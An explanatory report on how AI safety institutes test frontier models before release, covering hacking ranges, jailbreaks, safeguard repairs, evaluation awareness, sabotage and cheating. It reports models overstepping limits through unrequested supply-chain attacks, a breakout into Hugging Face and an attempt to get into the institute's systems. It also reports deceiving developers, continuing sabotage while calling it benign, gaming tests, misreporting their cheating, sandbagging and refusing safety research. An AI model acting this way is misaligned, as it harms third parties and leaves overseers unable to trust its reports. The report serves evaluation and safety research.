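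The interval reflects only chance variation between runs, and it assumes the runs are independent. It doesn't account for how the model would do with a different scaffold, a higher token limit or another simulated network. In the 2024 pilot, differences in prompting changed the SQuAD 2.0 score by 9.4 points, while the reported margins of error were under half a point. More runs with the same prompt would have narrowed those margins without bringing the institutes' scores closer together.

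### What NIST and the network ask evaluators to report

NIST's main guidance on running such tests is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) presented it in January as an initial public draft, open for comment until 31 March. The network's own advice for outside evaluators, published in July, built on AI 800-2 and still linked to the draft.

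The network's advice covers most of the things that had made scores differ in the joint exercises. Evaluators should record or report:

- what the test should measure and what it leaves out
- the model's version, the company serving it, and whether its safeguards were on
- prompts, temperature and other settings, including those they tried and dropped
- the number of attempts, and whether a score means one success in several attempts or an average
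- how often a grading model agrees with human markers on a sample
- a margin of error
- any sign that the model recognised the test

The network's answer to the question raised by the SQuAD 2.0 results is that evaluators should always mark different models' answers with the same criteria and graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An institute that wants to know the most a model can do should find the prompt that suits that model.

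The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to develop prompts and the rest for the final score, which is awkward for small benchmarks. On Cybench's 40 tasks, that would leave only 8 to 12 for the score, with a very wide margin of error. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

The network asks evaluators to keep full logs but doesn't ask them to publish the logs, so only another institute with access could properly check a result on dangerous capabilities.

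NIST published its guidance on statistics, AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in February 2026. In the announcement, *New Report*, the agency asks evaluators to state their statistical assumptions, give the uncertainty that fits them, and say which of two kinds of accuracy they mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

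If a model always solves the same 60 questions in a set of 100 and always fails the rest, its benchmark accuracy is 60% with no uncertainty, because repeating the test would give the same result. But another 100 questions of the same kind might happen to be easier or harder, so the 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is about 50% to 69%. One model can therefore clearly beat another on a benchmark without much evidence that it would also do better on new questions.

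NIST tested its approach on results from 22 models and three public benchmarks. It recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as CAISI did for V4 Pro. This method can give narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy than a simple average, but it rests on more assumptions about the data. It also separates variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. Models averaged about 83% on both puzzles about small tables and questions of formal logic. They answered each table puzzle more consistently, and most of the variation there was between questions. On the logic questions, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so extra attempts would help an evaluator more.

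Running a model 100 times on one cyber range would give a precise success rate for that simulated network, which is in effect a single question. To estimate how often the model could break into similar networks, an institute would have to build several and test the model on each.

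## What have tests before release found, and what did developers change?

### The joint tests of 2024

In November 2024, the American and British institutes published the results of their first joint pre-deployment test, which covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had given Anthropic their findings before the company released the model on 22 October. In December they published the results of a similar test of OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the two reports are still among the most detailed public accounts of what institutes measure before a release.

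The Sonnet exercise covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, each institute ran its own tests and compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, which were already publicly available. For o1, the institutes added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison and published no safeguard results.

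| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps are small for tests of this size. Sonnet trailed the best comparison model on the American hacking challenges by 2.5 percentage points, or one challenge out of 40. o1 stood out on the same set, solving 18 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved. Elsewhere, NIST judged o1 to be largely similar to the comparison models.

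In the Sonnet test, the institutes also deliberately tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, reasoning that an institute looking for danger should give the new model every advantage. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in the technical report that this could create arbitrary differences between models. The version of o1 they received had faults in calling tools and formatting output, so the testers rewrote prompts and helped the agent recover from errors. NIST thought that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher.

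The November and December results are hard to reconcile. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks in November. In December it was one of the models compared with o1, and the best of those scored 49%, so Sonnet's score must have dropped by at least eight points. On the British apprentice-level tasks, none of the same four models scored above 36% in November, but one scored 46% in December. Neither summary explains the changes, though the reworked agents may account for some of them. Whatever the cause, Sonnet's 36% and o1's 36% came from two different tests, so they don't show that the models were equal.

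Only the American institute published its biology findings. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research, and Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts in most categories. When given software for working with DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about those sequences. UK AISI withheld its biology findings for both models, so the public record is thinnest on the subject where a mistake could kill the most people. Some secrecy about these findings is sensible, for the same reasons that the test questions are sensitive.

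The American institute got past Sonnet's built-in protections in most cases with attacks that were already public, and the British institute found that it could routinely do the same. Anthropic knew this when it released the model. The decision was defensible on the evidence, because the other tests suggested that breaking the safeguards would give an attacker little beyond what existing models offered. The institutes told readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

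The results became public only after the models were released, four weeks later for Sonnet and 13 days later for o1. The developers' own documents did not provide these results. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) recorded that the institutes had tested a version of the model but left out what they found.

### Hacking tests in 2026

UK AISI's published 2026 results focus on hacking, and success rates are far higher than in earlier tests. The institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, on capture-the-flag challenges and two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, compared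 with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Claude Mythos Preview failed on the second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says the failure does not show that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part and the test could not measure what it could do beyond that.

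In May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint that it had received after its first post. This version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on the 32-step attack could easily be luck, as the calculation in the previous section shows, but the first success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the model really improved. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a later version of the same model can change capability estimates without any new release. A pre-deployment report on the April version would have understated what the May version could do.

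In the same results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 runs. UK AISI did not say there whether it tested GPT-5.5 before or after release.

The institute's shorter tasks were also too easy to show the limits of these two models. UK AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can finish with 80% reliability, measured by how long they would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but the institute couldn't say by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, even under a tight limit on the text they could process.

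The institute therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route to the goal. UK AISI spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

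On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two models had cracked its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)).

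Which version the institute tested, and when, differs from case to case:

| Model | Version and timing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | First version, before release | 32-step attack: 3 of 10 runs; Cooling Tower: never finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Newer checkpoint, received after the first results came out | 32-step attack: 6 of 10; Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Timing not stated with the results | 32-step attack: 3 of 10 |
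| GPT-6 Astra | Before release on 3 September, hacking filters off | Unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards off; results published three months after release | Zero Energy: 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Pre-release version, safeguards off; results published about two weeks after release | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs is strong evidence about this one network but weaker evidence about others. By the Wilson method described earlier, the result is consistent with a true success rate of about 76% to 100%. The range had automated protection on its machines but nobody watching for intruders. Its simulated company had no real users and kept everything on its own premises, which is now unusual. A set-up error also put the models further inside the network than UK AISI had intended, although they still had no login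 details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute will correct this in the next version and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

UK AISI treats these results as a minimum because it thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could improve on them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. He added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

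The private security firm Irregular was less impressed by the same model. It concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. These claims are hard to reconcile while each evaluator decides for itself what "hardened" means. Irregular also tested how well models avoid detection, which Zero Energy left out. GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that carries over to real networks, the models have become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at going unnoticed.

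### Attacks nobody asked for

The tests described so far measured what a model can do when told to attack. UK AISI also tested how likely GPT-6 Astra was to attack targets without permission. The institute gave the model a security-testing task with a defined scope, inside a simulation that included a fake internet. It switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block this sort of activity, and watched for a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

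GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. During these attacks, Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When the institute rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack (Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026)).

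Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 per model, which would mean 14 attacks by one model and 3 by the other. If both models were equally likely to attack, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference between Astra and Sol is probably real.

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Developers want models to ask, but here asking gave Astra a reply it could treat as permission.

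OpenAI had reached the opposite conclusion about the trend. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both results can be true, because ordinary coding work offers far fewer occasions to attack a stranger's software than a hacking exercise does. UK AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, and a more skilled model will complete more of those it starts. Customers should probably give more weight to OpenAI's figure if they use the model for office software, and to the institute's if they use it for security testing.

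UK AISI said the main weakness of its result was that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that it was in a simulation. The institute still thinks the model might attempt such attacks in the real world, and its own agents had acted against real people and organisations during a test in July. OpenAI's normal safeguards are designed to block these attacks, so the 29.2% figure applies if those safeguards fail, or inside a company that runs the model without them.

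### What developers repaired

OpenAI described the best-documented changes in September 2025. It worked with UK AISI to strengthen protections against biological misuse before GPT-5's release, and it closed security holes in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. The speed of this fix suggests that OpenAI changed the software around the model, because retraining would normally take longer.

Close access made these findings possible. UK AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it tools and safeguard details that they don't make public. Testers who know how a filter works can focus on its likely weak points, while an outsider would spend days guessing. So unless an institute reports what the company told it, readers can't tell whether a safeguard that testers broke in six hours would take a criminal six hours or six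 weeks to break.

NIST and OpenAI both say that repairs followed testing. NIST (2025) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations, which it did in partnership with UK AISI. OpenAI later repeated the point in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, naming capability assessments and biological-misuse safeguards as the areas concerned. These accounts are not really independent, because NIST referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. Measurements by the institute on the same system before and after the repair would settle the size of the effect.

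In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, based on two years of tests across the industry. Between model generations, the time the institute's red team needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. The department called this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

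That is real progress, but a determined attacker could still succeed with a day's work. The institute could get round the protections of every system it had tested, and some companies protected their models much better than others. The figure can't show how much of the improvement the institutes caused, because developers were building stronger filters anyway, with their own red teams and private testing firms looking for holes. A count of vulnerabilities found or repaired would be more direct evidence, but the headline findings in the department's announcement don't include one.

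Safeguards had also become more important by then. In late 2024, a leading model fell short of human experts on most of the American institute's biology questions. A year later, the department said that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts do laboratory work they couldn't have done before. The tests differ, so they don't measure a trend, but a jailbreak in 2025 gave an attacker access to much greater capabilities than one in 2024.

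OpenAI uses regression testing, which checks new models against a set of jailbreaks found in earlier testing, and says it did so for GPT-6 Astra. If the company adds a jailbreak that an institute reported to this set, that single report could help protect every later model. OpenAI does not state in the system card which jailbreaks in the set came from institutes.

Nearly all public information about individual fixes comes from the companies that made them. A company has good reason to announce a vulnerability it fixed in a day, but none to announce one that took three months or that it judged too hard to fix, and publishing an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers. The institutes can't easily publish the missing cases themselves, since they depend on the same companies for access. This selective record shows that testing sometimes leads to fixes, but not how often. OpenAI's figure of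 more than a dozen vulnerability reports counts what UK AISI sent, which may differ from the number of vulnerabilities OpenAI fixed.

Developers are also selective about unfavourable findings. Gooding pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra omitted independent findings that appeared in the model's system card. Fewer people read the system card than the announcement. Gooding writes for Socket, which sells protection against supply-chain attacks and gains from alarm about them, but anyone can compare the two documents.

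### Has a finding held up a release?

No developer or institute has publicly attributed a delayed release to an institute's finding. OpenAI cited mainly its own evidence in the clearest recent case of a company treating a launch as dangerous. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this to internal evaluations and expert assessments. The company then investigated further, concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and released it on 3 September.

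In the meantime, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, isolated its internal work on the model more strictly and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. For customers, it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI attributed some of these controls to its own finding about Astra's abilities and others to an incident in July, when its agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Judging by what the company has published, that incident appears to have led to more changes at OpenAI that summer than any institute's test did.

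UK AISI tested Astra before the launch, and OpenAI released the model with its filters on. Whether the supply-chain results influenced those filters is unknown. It is also unknown whether testing influenced the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that, after the institute tested a pre-release version, it released the model with stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help and an extra security review for anyone wanting wider access (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). The order of events is equally consistent with OpenAI responding to the test and with it having planned the safeguards months before.

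The institute's results did change the government's actions. TRT Haber reports that UK AISI shared the Zero Energy findings with the prime minister before publishing them. On the day of publication, the NCSC told British organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to repair vulnerabilities within hours. By then the model had been on sale for about two weeks. An earlier warning would have given defenders more time but would also have disclosed a company's unreleased product.

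The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and planned to publish the model's weights later that month, a step it could not reverse. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment after the launch but before the weights were due. They found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models at hacking, so the result gave Moonshot little reason to reconsider releasing the weights.

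Governments can also block a model themselves, as the Commerce Department did with two Anthropic models in 2026. CAISI had little part in that decision, so the block isn't evidence that an institute's finding stopped the models.

Tests may have delayed a release even though no delay is publicly known. A company that postponed a launch by a week to fix something would have no duty to announce it, and launch dates are usually secret until shortly before the day. The institutes don't recommend for or against release, so a finding can delay a model only if the developer decides that it should. The public record supports the narrower claim that institutes' findings have changed the protections around some models, before release in the case of GPT-5.

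Better disclosure by developers would make the question easier to answer. OpenAI has proposed a list of what a published evaluation should disclose, similar to the international network's, but the list omits what the developer changed after the evaluation.

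## How can a model pass a test and still be dangerous?

A model can be dangerous even if a careful evaluation finds that it can't finish an attack or that it behaved well in every scenario. Institutes don't issue pass marks, but companies and officials still treat some results as passes, and most readers of findings like these will conclude that the risk is low. That conclusion can be wrong for several reasons, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

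### Low scores and short testing windows

A model that fails a task in a test might succeed with a different prompt, scaffold or token limit. Capability scores are therefore lower bounds, and the model's true capability may be well above them. The three institutes' 2024 pilot showed that differences in prompting can shift a score by several points.

People often want an upper bound on a model's abilities instead. A developer may want to argue that its model has no offensive hacking ability as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. UK AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024. These arguments need evidence that evaluators tried hard to make the model succeed. They also weaken over time, because later users will have better tools and may succeed where the evaluators failed.

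In 2024 the AI Security Institute left open how much effort to spend on drawing out each model's abilities when time is short. It aimed to match the effort to the risk, for example by using more specialised methods where it was worried about well-resourced attackers. That is sensible, but it requires the institute to estimate a model's danger before running the test meant to measure it.

Evaluators and developers rarely disclose how long a pre-deployment test lasted. The documented cases range from a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to several weeks for an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

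More staff and computers only partly make up for a short testing period, because elicitation happens in rounds. The evaluator runs the model, reads what went wrong, changes the scaffold and runs it again. On UK AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. At that pace, a one-week test (168 hours) would allow three rounds, with about 40 hours left for reading transcripts and rewriting the scaffold. Running 50 copies at once would make each round's score more precise, but it wouldn't leave time for a fourth round.

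The institutes' main response is to prepare their tests before the model arrives. This saves time but can't replace elicitation, which needs the model itself. Tests written in advance are also suited to the models that existed at the time, which is how UK AISI ended up with only six hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more.

Developers can shorten the remaining work by sharing what they already know about their model. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up the scaffold of its coding agent, Codex (METR, 2026). Such a guide can save evaluators days, but they then depend partly on the company's account of how its model works best.

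### When the model recognises the test

A test of how a model behaves is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI training run they studied together. In an Apollo experiment, o3 took covert actions more often after researchers removed remarks about being in a test from its written reasoning.

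Agents can also work out where they are by examining their environment. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own research platform and took steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It also reasoned that it was in an evaluation. The institute doubts that removing as much detail as possible would solve the problem, because a computer with no trace of any user would look odd too.

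UK AISI has therefore tried to make its tests more realistic and to measure whether it succeeded. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers built the tests on Petri, the automated testing tool, and imitated Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, so that a model would appear to be working as a research assistant inside Anthropic.

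To check how realistic the simulation was, researchers took records of their colleagues using the real Claude Code and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They then showed models one transcript of each kind and asked which was the evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The simulated surroundings were convincing, but models still picked out the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work. Better simulation may not fix this, because testing whether a model would sabotage safety research requires giving it safety research to do, and models may seldom get such work in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues point out that a task that makes a model suspicious doesn't undermine the test if the task is equally common in real use, since the model would be just as suspicious there. That argument doesn't cover dangerous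 tasks that nobody has yet given to a model.

They also counted how often models mentioned the possibility of a test without any prompting:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, pre-release version | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than the older model, but it did slightly better when the researchers asked both to tell the sabotage tests from real use. A drop in how often models mention tests is therefore weak evidence that the tests have become more convincing.

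Petri complicates the count further, because its auditor model can rewind a conversation when the tested model's output states that it may be in an evaluation. An evaluator who read only the final version of each conversation would miss those statements. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate figures for the final version, any version, and the average over all versions.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

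None of the four models sabotaged the work. Two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, often refused to help with research they described as inappropriate or concerning, such as work that would reduce a model's autonomy. These refusals make the absence of sabotage less informative, because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from April 2026, covers four newer Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The two pre-release models almost never refused. The institute ran 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage.

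The institute also added a harder test, in which another model wrote the beginning of a sabotage attempt, with reasoning and actions, and the model under test had to take over from there. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose history included reasoning about sabotage, it presented the work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why.

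Both results can be true, because a model that never starts sabotage may still go along with it. This could matter in a company where one model picks up another's unfinished work. But UK AISI considers the second test less direct evidence, because a model may never meet such a situation in real use. In the first test, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved well because they recognised a test. A model inclined to sabotage would pass every test it recognised if, as Souly and colleagues suggest it might, it acted only where it was confident that nobody would catch it.

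### Changing the surroundings on purpose

Evaluators can change a test's surroundings and see how the model's behaviour changes, instead of trying to build one perfectly realistic test. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) did this in 11 simulated workplaces with 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. In one workplace, the model sorts messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends shutting the model down. The researchers counted how often models suppressed messages like that one or did something else people would disapprove of.

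The researchers varied 12 features of the model's surroundings independently. Six were strategic, meaning they changed what the model stood to gain. These included whether its aims conflicted with those of the humans, whether someone was threatening to replace it, and whether people would review its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to consult humans.

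The two groups had about equal influence on behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports that giving a model an explicit goal and putting its goal in conflict with people's each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. If a model misbehaved 1% of the time, either change would raise the rate to about 1.5%. Both together would raise it to about 2.2% if the effects multiply, as the researchers' statistical model assumes.

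A propensity score therefore describes a model's behaviour under the conditions in which evaluators measured it. Telling a model not to do things people would object to also had a large effect, so a test that includes this instruction is weak evidence of how the model will behave for a customer who leaves it out. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend studying how rates change between conditions rather than relying on a single rate. But their method can't explain why a model reacts to a goal conflict, which makes its behaviour hard to predict in situations nobody has simulated.

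### How far evaluators can detect awareness and sandbagging

Evaluators can only partly detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The easiest sign to find is a written remark, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internals, it found signs of this unspoken recognition about eight times as often as it found the model saying so. A model that can tell tests from real use when asked may still not have noticed that it was being tested while it was working.

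Sandbagging is harder to establish because a model that underperforms on purpose gives the same wrong answer as one that doesn't know. Järviniemi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models concealed their abilities, though only in artificial settings. A model might also underperform without choosing to, because people might manipulate it so that it fails particular tests, as the AI Security Institute warned in 2024.

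Uneven scores are one warning sign of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. If a model solves hard chemistry problems but fails easy questions about nerve agents, something is suppressing its answers, although ordinary safety training could produce the same pattern. Testing a helpful-only version removes most of that ambiguity, and a little fine-tuning can bring out a hidden skill. In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Even a good method can catch only the kinds of sandbagging it is designed to detect, so finding none doesn't prove a low score reflects the model's real ability.

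### Cheating

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. But once evaluators know that some of its successes came from cheating, they have to decide what its real score is, and they may set it too low.

In late 2025 CAISI searched its old test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The model doesn't have to intend to break a rule, because the score is misleading either way. Sometimes a model finds the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, and sometimes it satisfies the program that marks the test without doing the task.

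| Test | How models cheated | Share of records in which this produced a success |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up a later version of the code, which contained the fix | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that it passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

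These are minimum figures because the language models used as reviewers in the search may have missed cases. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI reported that every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. One of the tests was impossible to solve because of a set-up error. The model working on it wrote a program on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's systems. The attempt set off a security alert and failed.

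UK AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more. But CAISI's *Background* cites a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. A model can only pass an impossible test by cheating, so that study may partly have measured skill at finding loopholes, while UK AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked.

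METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a result. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon three ways:

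| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work, so that estimate is nearly useless. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its long tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, which nobody tested. The 11.3-hour estimate could therefore be far too low, and quoting it alone leaves out that it depends on how the cheating attempts were scored.

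METR did not consider any of the three a robust measure. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, partly from the long-term trend and partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR, an outside evaluator, relied partly on the developer's own results to reach it.

Evaluators can't detect cheating just by asking the model. When UK AISI questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models often didn't acknowledge them, and they described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Models also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating itself. The institute therefore has a language model read every record and also reviews records manually. It believes that no undetected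 cheating has inflated its published scores. These checks use up testing time, and UK AISI expects them to become harder to do properly as models are released faster.

CAISI also tries to prevent cheating. It now runs coding tests without internet access and lets models reach only approved sites during hacking tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It has rewritten vague instructions, and it recommends automatically failing attempts that break the rules where such attempts are common.

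Restricting internet access during a test can make a model look less capable than it would be in the hands of a real attacker, who has the whole internet. When Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, and some of that drop could have come from losing legitimate help. CAISI acknowledges the trade-off and decides case by case. An institute should probably restrict access if it wants a fair comparison between models. If it wants to know the worst a model could do, it should probably leave access open and read the test records carefully.

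METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring caught these problems, it would probably catch worse ones too. A later model with far fewer visible problems might worry METR more, since it could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts by Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR considers it impossible to check for such concealment in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

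### When the test stands in for something else

Evaluators can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they rely on substitute tasks. Two studies from February 2026 used models from around mid-2025 and got very different results depending on the substitute.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with models also scored higher than experts without them on three of the four question sets that experts had attempted.

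In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 participants with minimal laboratory experience into two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no laboratory instruction, and had to work out which materials to use.

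The AI models had little visible effect on the most important outcome, completing the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

High scores on questions don't show that a model makes a novice dangerous. Handling cells and equipment takes practice that a text answer can't provide, and people don't always get a model's best answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often did better alone than novices did when using them. In the laboratory, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

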